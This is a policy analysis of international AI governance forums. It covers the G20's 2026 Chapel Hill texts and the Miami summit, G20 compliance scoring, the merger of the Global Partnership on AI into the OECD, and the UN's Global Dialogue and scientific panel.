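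South Africa relied heavily on permanent organisations for this work. The statement thanks UNESCO, the OECD, ITU, the International Labour Organization and the African Development Bank, among others, as "knowledge partners". It also mentions two UN resolutions and ITU's AI for Good, but none of the AI summits, although the Paris summit took place seven months earlier. The leaders welcomed the task force's work in their Johannesburg declaration on 22 November 2025 and reaffirmed the 2019 principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The United States, which was about to take over the presidency, boycotted the G20 summit.

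### Chapel Hill: the American position and the agreed texts

On 1 and 2 September 2026, the United States hosted G20 technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Just before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) called this a procedural argument, because the United States was not proposing rules of its own but trying to prevent the creation of institutions that could write them. Vance had criticised heavy regulation at the Paris summit, but the new position also concerned who might regulate.

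Canada signalled beforehand that it would push for safety and public trust to count alongside innovation, Stan reported. The Chinese embassy had left open whether China would send anyone, but the country's vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, attended. According to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, he called for a fair and broadly supported system of global AI governance, defended open-source AI, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting international AI standards. He also met the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations.

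The ministers agreed on a joint statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six parts as innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The ministers also endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of 24 aims for taking a technology from the laboratory to widespread use. In a third text, the G20 (2026) set out nine "AI Prosperity Objectives", mostly about training. All three texts are voluntary.

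The texts contain little that a summit on severe risks could use. The ministers support "risk-based approaches" to particular sectors and mention protecting people from risks, but they don't name any dangers of advanced AI, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The word "safety" occurs once in the three documents, in a passage on comparing test data to make trade easier. Part of the Canadian position remains, since the ministers often describe the AI they want as "trustworthy" and see public trust as a condition for adoption.

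Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate and write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, gave commercial drones as an example of such a problem, because aviation law did not anticipate large-scale deliveries, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Under the principles, governments should also weigh the downsides of adopting a technology late or not at all. The principles apply to emerging technologies in general and do not mention AI by name.

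This is close to what Washington wanted. In prepared remarks, which GDN Online published from a Reuters report, Kratsios asked countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", and the final wording is only slightly softer. But none of the three texts contains a promise to avoid new oversight bodies, although several news reports say otherwise. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the Carolina Principles as calling on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. The reporters may have combined the American briefing with the agreed text. A government could follow the principles fully and still create an agency to deal with a gap in its laws.

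The texts also contain almost no references to existing international institutions. The ministers acknowledge the 2019 G20 AI Principles but do not name the UN, the OECD or the AI summits. They want members to keep control of their own policies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The Carolina Principles refer to international standards from "standards development organizations" but do not give the UN the leading role that China had asked for.

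South Africa's text from a year earlier mentioned the AI for Africa Initiative, deepfakes, indigenous languages and UN agencies. The ministers left out all of these and wrote "fundamental freedoms" where the earlier text had "human rights". Both texts cover AI in public services, training and each country's right to set its own rules.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed. TechRepublic considered it unusual for the United States, China, Russia and Europe to agree on AI policy at all. The texts require very little of anyone, which probably explains much of the unanimity. The EU can keep its AI Act because the advice on sector rules applies only "where appropriate" and subject to existing law, and China can continue to promote the UN elsewhere. China did object the same week to parts of a G20 finance ministers' statement on trade imbalances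 and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

The finance ministers discussed the kind of risk that the innovation ministers left out. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20, told them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* reports that members at the finance meeting supported investment in AI but stressed the need to manage risks to finance and other sectors. A summit that wants the G20's attention on a specific AI risk might therefore do better with the finance ministers than with the innovation ministers.

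For the summit series, the American position matters more than the Carolina Principles. Nothing the G20 agreed in Chapel Hill prevents Switzerland from proposing a permanent secretariat in Geneva, but the United States might oppose it as another new AI body, even if the secretariat only kept records. Giving the work to an existing organisation would be easier to defend.

### The Miami summit

The G20 leaders will meet at Trump National Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 9 December, they had not agreed on a declaration. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), Global Governance Media's collection of articles by leaders and experts, lists three themes on its cover: economic growth, energy and innovation through technology. The Chapel Hill texts are the most likely basis for any agreement the leaders reach on AI.

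The United States has tried to narrow the rest of the agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegates on the sherpas' meeting in Washington at the end of June. They said American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One delegate thought the Americans saw the summit mainly as a setting for a photograph of Trump and Xi.

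In early December the members still disagreed about the text, mainly over American demands to rewrite world trade rules, according to *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The sherpas planned a final meeting for 10 to 12 December (Focal News, *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit*, 2026). Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, hoped for an agreed leaders' statement and warned that failure would send a very negative signal to the world (Вести, *Шерпа России в G20 надеется на согласование итогового заявления саммита в Майами*). A trade dispute could therefore block the whole declaration, including any paragraph on AI that every member accepts.

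The Trump administration has barred President Cyril Ramaphosa and other South African officials from the G20 summit because of a diplomatic falling-out, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026). Trump has accused South Africa of supporting Hamas and growing close to Iran, and his administration has made the baseless claim that the South African government is allowing a genocide of white farmers. The American list of participants adds Poland, as The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported in October. The headline of Dominican Republic Post's *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026) lists the UN among those not invited.

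Most G20 members opposed South Africa's exclusion because they feared it would damage the group's legitimacy, according to *Прошли демаршем* (Костина, 2026). They failed to stop it. The G20's main advantage over the AI summits is that everyone knows who belongs to it, but this case shows that a determined host can still keep a member out. It is unclear whether the ban already applied in Chapel Hill. Lutnick's figure of 20 is one short of the full membership, though he may have been thinking of the group's name.

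### How well members keep their promises on AI

The G20 has no staff to check whether members do what they promise. The nearest thing to a check is the work of an outside body, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. After each summit, the group selects some of the leaders' promises and searches public documents and news reports for what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for doing the opposite. The group converts the average score (S) into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so an average of 0 becomes 50%. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) explains the method.

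| Summit | AI promise assessed | What earned a full score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 2021 | Carry out the G20 AI Principles, with attention to small firms | Concrete steps in all five policy areas of the principles, some of them for small firms | +0.45 (73%) |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | Some action on cooperation and some on governance | +1.00 (100%) |
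| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | None among the 13 promises assessed | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In the Rome study, ten members, including the United States, China and India, received the full score of +1. Nine, including Canada, Germany and Russia, received 0, and South Africa received −1. Two years later, all 20 members the researchers assessed received the full score. The African Union joined in 2023, and the researchers began covering it with the Rio summit.

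This is not evidence of improvement, because the test had become much easier. For Rome, Dawe and colleagues required steps such as funding, new institutions or changes in the law, and did not count mere declarations or taking part in discussions. For New Delhi, the promise itself included discussions, and Raina and Batra counted verbal support as cooperation. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN resolution that every other G20 member could also claim, because the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. The scorers also changed. A Russian research centre worked with the Toronto group on the Rome report, and one of its researchers led the AI chapter, but the two teams have published separately since the New Delhi summit.

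We cannot tell from either score whether the G20 caused anything, because governments had their own reasons to fund AI research in 2022 and to attend AI meetings in 2024. The study is still useful to anyone drafting a summit text because the Rome promise was specific enough for ten members to fall short, whereas a promise to hold more discussions is almost impossible to break.

The Rio study does not cover AI, but it measures how well the United States, which holds the current presidency, kept its G20 promises. Members scored 70% on average across the 13 promises, and the United States scored lowest, at 27%. On the promise closest to AI, about the transparency of digital platforms, the average was 79% and the United States complied partially. The Rio summit took place in November 2024, two months before the American government changed, so most of the assessment period fell under a government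 that had not made the promises. Many promises from an AI summit would also pass to governments that had not made them.

### Proposals on computing power

Researchers have also suggested that the G20 could help countries share more fairly the computing power needed to train and run AI, a narrower subject than AI governance as a whole. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* on 24 September 2026, three weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting. The same group had earlier published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the AI summits should move from improvisation to a more formal structure.

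The idea of a G20 agreement on computing power had already come up during Brazil's presidency. A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the presidency, argued that a few actors decide how AI develops, while the results affect people everywhere. It pointed out that AI in one country can destroy jobs in another through global supply chains, that the environmental effects of data centres cross borders, and that harmful uses spread quickly. The brief concluded that a G20 agreement could set fairer norms for computing power and help countries overcome their rivalries.

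The G20 is better suited to discussing access to computing power than many other subjects. Radu describes computing infrastructure as highly concentrated, and the group includes the countries with the most of it as well as many that want more. South Africa's AI for Africa Initiative made access to computing power a G20 topic in 2025. In Chapel Hill, the ministers still affirmed the value of investing in computing resources and wanted students to have access to high-performance computers.

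But investing in their own computers does not commit countries to sharing them. The AI for Africa Initiative depended on voluntary contributions, and the next presidency left it out of its texts. Any agreement that moved computing power between countries would also need the consent of both China and the United States, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A voluntary fund or a programme that gives researchers access to computing power seems more realistic than common rules on who may have the hardware. An AI summit could announce such a programme, but someone would have to run it after the G20 presidency changed.

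### The United States, China and India at one table

Supporters of the G20 usually argue that it brings together the three countries without which global rules on AI would mean little. It also includes the home countries of more AI companies than the G7 does. Of the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 14 have their headquarters in a G20 country, compared with 11 in the G7. The G20 adds China's Zhipu.ai and two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung. The other two signatories are from the UAE.

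The G20's main advantage over the AI summits is that officials from all three countries meet many times a year, between summits as well as at them. Switzerland could use those meetings to test a draft for Geneva without asking the G20 to adopt anything. The G20 adds less as a way to bring the three governments together, because the AI summits already do that and, as the American boycott of Johannesburg showed, the G20 cannot guarantee their presence either.

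If it did ask, every member would have to accept the text, because the G20 works by consensus, so any one of them could block it. The *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) by the IEJ, a South African think tank, describes a trade-off between ambition and agreement in the Johannesburg declaration. Chapel Hill is another example, because the ministers there agreed unanimously on AI texts that leave out the technology's most serious dangers. It would be much harder to get every member to accept a proposal for thresholds of severe risk, which ministers at the Seoul summit wanted to develop.

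The rule also gives Russia a veto. Russia did not attend the Bletchley summit, and Ukraine, which did, has no seat in the G20. Governments may be reluctant to discuss weaknesses in advanced models, or how to protect them from theft, with Russian officials present. Supporters of the G20 could answer that at least some discussions of AI risk should include a major military power like Russia. That argument is fair for questions of war and peace but weaker for company commitments, since none of the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments is Russian.

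The yearly change of presidency may be the largest problem for work that takes several years. The 2019 principles have survived every change, probably because the OECD maintains the original text and reaffirming them takes little effort. Projects that needed money or attention have done less well. In September 2025, South Africa thanked UN agencies for their help, but by September 2026 the ministers no longer mentioned the agencies. Before the Johannesburg summit, Chan, who heads a technology project at LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank in London, proposed that the leaders order detailed plans for how G20 members would support the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Such a plan could outlast a presidency because the UN would still need the support, whoever chaired the G20.

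The next change of presidency may help the AI summits, because the United Kingdom, which started the series, takes over for 2027. South Korea, the second host, follows in 2028. In the Miami collection, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, titled his article "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda", and Xi Jinping called for "just, equitable" AI governance in the title of his. The Geneva summit will take place during the British presidency, so Britain will have a reason to take up its results in the G20, but only about half a year to do so.

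## The Global Partnership on AI: a separate initiative absorbed by the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) held yearly summits on AI before the Bletchley series began. Governments founded it in 2020 as a separate body with its own council and expert groups, and the OECD housed its secretariat. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work. GPAI first borrowed the OECD's staff and later adopted its rules and budget as well, and the AI summits might copy either arrangement.

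### From a G7 proposal to a partnership

The idea came from the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the two countries issued on 7 June, just before Canada hosted the G7 summit. They wanted an international study group that could become a global reference point for research on AI. That December, at a G7 conference, they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments to guide AI policy. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) explains that the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

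Every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The Trump administration argued that too much attention to regulation would slow American innovation, and joined only in May 2020, after a year of negotiations. Michael Kratsios, who co-hosted the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill six years later, was then the White House's chief technology officer. He said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), an Associated Press report. He also presented it as a way for democracies to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. Brookings adds that the panel became a partnership because Washington wanted no association with the climate panel.

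Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. They included all the G7 countries, as well as India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set up four expert groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

### A summit process with its own staff

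GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave the partnership much of what the AI summits lack. Each year, members elected a new chair, who served one year each as incoming, lead and outgoing chair. This formal troika settled the order of hosts in advance. The lead chair normally hosted a yearly summit, where ministers met as the Ministerial Council and the experts held their own plenary. If a member objected, the council could adopt most decisions by a two-thirds majority.

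The experts had considerable independence. They served as individuals for three-year terms, could nominate themselves, and held six of the twelve seats on the Steering Committee, which drew up the work plan. Their reports needed approval from the experts leading the project, but not from governments.

The OECD secretariat prepared GPAI's government meetings and kept the records, but had to stay out of the technical content of the experts' work. Canada and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris to support the experts, and Japan later added a third in Tokyo. Each publication carried a disclaimer that GPAI was separate from the OECD.

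### Why the partnership merged

GPAI and the OECD were doing similar work. The OECD started its own network of AI experts in 2020, the year GPAI began, and a working party of government officials on AI in 2022. Brookings argues that the OECD's experts produced things governments could use, including a definition of AI, a method for classifying AI systems and a way to track incidents, while GPAI produced little of use.

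Funding was a second problem. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. By 2024 each member's share was €54,000, which gave the secretariat about €1.6 million a year if all 29 members paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million. The centres had money from their own governments, but other countries found it almost impossible to pay into an institution that belonged to France or Canada.

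The experts also had little influence on policy, despite their seats on the Steering Committee. Many had joined expecting to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The terms of reference therefore steered it away from "high-level AI norms or policy". This restriction persuaded the United States to join but frustrated many of the experts. Members other than France and Canada felt little ownership of GPAI because the French and Canadian centres organised the substantive work.

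These problems explain why a merger made sense, but its timing depended on a hosting contract. In December 2023, ministers still promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen the partnership's "independent and unique identity". The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat expired the same month, and talks on a new one had failed. Members extended the agreement to 30 June 2024 and asked a working group of about 18 members to find a solution. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name.

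Members chose the joint partnership in March, according to GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merger. Their officials approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object in writing. Ministers announced the result in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. A secretariat for the AI summits could face the same difficulty if its host agreed to house it only for a fixed term, since a dispute over renewal could then threaten the whole series.

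### What changed in July 2024

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the OECD | Separate body with a secretariat at the OECD | Joint partnership under the OECD's rules of procedure |
| Members | 29, including the EU | 44 countries and the EU |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objects | Consensus |
| Experts' formal role | Half the seats and votes on the Steering Committee | Observers in the main working body, without a vote |
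| Reports in GPAI's name | Approved by the experts who led the project | Approved by the member governments |
| Yearly contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |

The merger brought in every OECD country that had not already joined GPAI. The six members from outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. In their New Delhi declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers promised that all members would take part "without distinction or disparities". The OECD also began arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. The budget limits this equality, because the partnership approves its own budget but that budget is ultimately part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt.

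The new arrangement is more secure than the old one. Its core funding comes from the OECD's regular budget, so members no longer need a separate hosting agreement that can expire. One secretariat now does the work that two did before, and officials who write OECD policy on AI attend the same meetings as GPAI's other members.

Consensus makes it easier for one government to block a decision. In Belgrade in December 2024, ministers agreed on the text of a declaration but could adopt it only once every delegation had completed its internal approvals, according to the minutes (GPAI, 2025). At the AI summits, a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without blocking it for the others.

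The experts gave up the most in the merger. They can speak but not vote in the Plenary, the main working body of government officials, and they sit on the Steering Group, which only prepares proposals. To publish something the governments have not approved, they have to use a separate "affiliated" brand, find their own funding and give members three weeks to comment. In exchange, they have a more direct route to the people who write policy. This may be a fair trade for reports on good practice, but it would be a poor one for the International AI Safety Report, because any member could hold up a finding it disliked.

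### The New Delhi council of February 2026

GPAI's council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. In its statement (GPAI, 2026), the council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, bringing the total to 46 countries and the EU. Ministers wanted to admit more countries "on the basis of shared values".

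The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out three conditions for joining. A country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts. All existing members must then agree. They seem to interpret the shared values flexibly. In Belgrade, ministers counted individual liberty and democratic values among them, but 14 months later they welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

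Most of the projects in the work plan need permanent staff. The OECD secretariat will track more national AI policies, publish live data on computing capacity and investment, study AI agents, and help more companies use the Hiroshima reporting framework. It will also develop a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership and examine AI in agriculture. None of the listed projects addresses the Seoul ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds.

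GPAI also plans to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, an AI Impact Summit project. Under the plan, the OECD will call for more open-source tools to add to its existing catalogue for trustworthy AI. This is a small example of an AI summit getting staff and some follow-up without its own secretariat.

### Did the merger succeed?

The ministers in New Delhi praised the merger as a success, and some evidence supports them. The partnership survived the end of its hosting agreement, has gained members and now has more than 500 experts. It has also stayed close to the AI summits. According to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, a GPAI meeting in Paris in 2025 drew more than 50 ministers, and Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented its conclusions. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General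 India AI Impact* reports that Cormann mentioned the partnership's growth to 46 countries in a speech at the New Delhi summit.

Much of this evidence, though, comes from the people responsible for the merger. Brookings expected the combined body to be "much stronger than the two individual parts", but it published that forecast only two months after the announcement. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) still found that nobody could hold GPAI to account for carrying out its projects.

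Others saw the merger as a loss of standing for GPAI. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) called the outcome unexpected for such an ambitious plan and said GPAI was becoming "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which non-members had a say. As soon as ministers announced the merger, GPAI's website stopped being updated and directed visitors to the OECD's site. Five months later, GPAI ministers in Belgrade had to confirm the partnership's name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

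GPAI's yearly summit has also become less distinct. Slovakia planned a GPAI summit for 25 and 26 November 2025, with its own Bratislava Declaration, according to the Council of the European Union. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes that week's gathering in Bratislava as an AI Forum that combined a summit on AI with two meetings on education. The GPAI council may have met as part of the forum, but the forum did not carry the partnership's name. Three months later, the council met on the margins of a summit organised by others.

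The merger is probably not the main cause of GPAI's low profile. Ministers were already promising to raise its visibility in 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, which had no staff, attracted far more attention. The OECD preserved GPAI's work and gave it a budget, but could not supply the political interest that Macron and Trudeau had brought to the project in 2018.

The merger has done less for developing countries, which were supposed to benefit from the lower fee. An OECD official told Science|Business that Africa was "a focus" for new members. Senegal is still the only African member, and both countries that have joined since the merger are wealthy.

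### China, India and the limits of membership

India is the best evidence that an organisation can host partnerships that include non-members. It has never joined the OECD, but it helped found GPAI and negotiated the merger as chair in 2024. Under the new rules, it can block a decision just as France or the United States can. A similar partnership would let an AI summit use OECD staff without excluding India.

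China is not a member, and Lele and Pradhan argue that this reduces the reach of any norms GPAI develops. The merger did not cause China's absence, since GPAI already required members to share the OECD's principles and the United States had joined partly to counter China. China might be willing to accept those principles, since it accepted the G20 version in 2019. But a single member could now block a Chinese application, which previously would have needed the support of two-thirds of the members.

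Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, 20 belong to GPAI. The other eight are China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the UAE. Every country that has hosted an AI summit is a member, as is Switzerland. However, if the Geneva summit handed its unfinished work to GPAI in 2027, the UAE would host the next summit without a vote on that work.

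## The United Nations: a global dialogue and a scientific panel beside the summits

China and the UAE are not members of GPAI, but they belong to the United Nations, as does every other country that has hosted or plans to host an AI summit. The UN now has two AI bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all 193 member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess AI research. The Dialogue competes with the AI summits for ministers' time. The panel's work partly overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park.

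### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution

Governments agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The idea for the panel came from a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. In the Compact, governments also asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI "capacity-building", which means helping countries, mostly poorer ones, acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and govern the technology.

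Negotiating the details took another 11 months. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under it, the Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, always alongside an existing UN meeting. Its topics are safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, social and economic effects, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software and models. The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot make rules. Each year the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary.

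Neither the scientific panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), stated only that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain, but the final version limits the activities of both bodies to that domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks out of its first report, though it did discuss the misuse of these technologies by terrorists and other non-state groups. Military and non-state uses are hard to separate, because a model that can help a terrorist group make a pathogen can also help a military make one. A summit that wanted to take up military AI could not rely on the mandate of either UN body.

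The Assembly gave the two bodies no new budget. UN staff support them "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may donate as long as the contributions are public.

The bodies are also not guaranteed to last. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing, puts the review in May 2027, at the same time as the second Dialogue, but the resolution places it several months later. The briefing also summarises a discussion in which some policy experts said that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution provides for a meeting every year but fixes a place only for 2026 and 2027. Summit work handed to the Dialogue would depend on a renewal,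 much as GPAI once depended on its hosting agreement with the OECD.

### Forty experts

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call for panel members, as the resolution required. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. Guterres recommended 40 names, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The 40 come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Their terms run until February 2029.

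The panel's members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation, paid for part of the work. The UN's digital office runs the secretariat, and editors from the United Nations University answer to the panel on content.

Governments have no say over the panel's text once they have appointed its members, who serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line.

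Some governments still doubted the panel's independence. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. The British representative urged the panel to publish rules on how it writes reports, uses evidence and handles disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In its first report, the panel said only that the text had the "broad consensus" of its members and that nobody had to endorse every point. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in the magazine Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

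### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue opened at Palexpo on 6 July 2026, just before ITU's AI for Good summit in the same building. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but that is the number entitled to attend. Even the lowest count, 163, is well above the roughly 118 countries that attended the New Delhi summit.

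The organisers had spent six months on consultations, which produced over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups that responded, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. This makes the Dialogue less likely to take over safety, the original subject of the AI summits, because only governments will negotiate its outcome.

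China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on bridging AI divides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). Five months earlier, China had asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The EU called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue is not allowed to discuss.

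Governments did not negotiate a declaration. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views coming together:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
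- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes on the agenda, but none of the four areas concerns the dangers of the most capable systems. The text is a summary by two ambassadors, so it is not binding. For Geneva, it is mainly useful as a record of what a very large number of governments will accept without much argument.

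### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. A month later, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch in New York, it told the Security Council that it opposed UN governance of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

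Eight days after that vote, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Yet his government endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and later agreed on three AI texts with the G20. The United States seems willing to sign voluntary statements as long as they don't give authority to a standing international body.

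The United States has not boycotted the UN process either. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke at the Dialogue in July about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". Switzerland can therefore expect American officials to come to both New York and Geneva in 2027. But if the Swiss proposed that a UN body take over the summits' unfinished work, they would probably lose American support for the text.

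### Two scientific reports, one chair

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest surviving project of the summit series. An interim version appeared six months after Bletchley, in time for Seoul, and full editions followed shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The latest is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Bengio leads the summits' report and co-leads the UN's. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, also worked on the summits' report and sits on the panel that wrote the UN's.

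| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Authors | Over 100 experts, chaired by Bengio | 40 experts, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser | The Assembly appointed the members |
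| Final say over the text | The experts | The panel |
| Staff and money | Secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute | UN staff, with donations from three governments and a foundation |
| Scope | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without military uses |
| Published | February 2026, before the New Delhi summit | July 2026, before the Geneva Dialogue |

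The two reports share their central idea, which both call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, acting may no longer help. The scientific panel cites the Safety Report for this idea and for the point that outsiders depend largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that a system is safe. It also cites the report on the weakness of existing governance tools and the misuse of open models.

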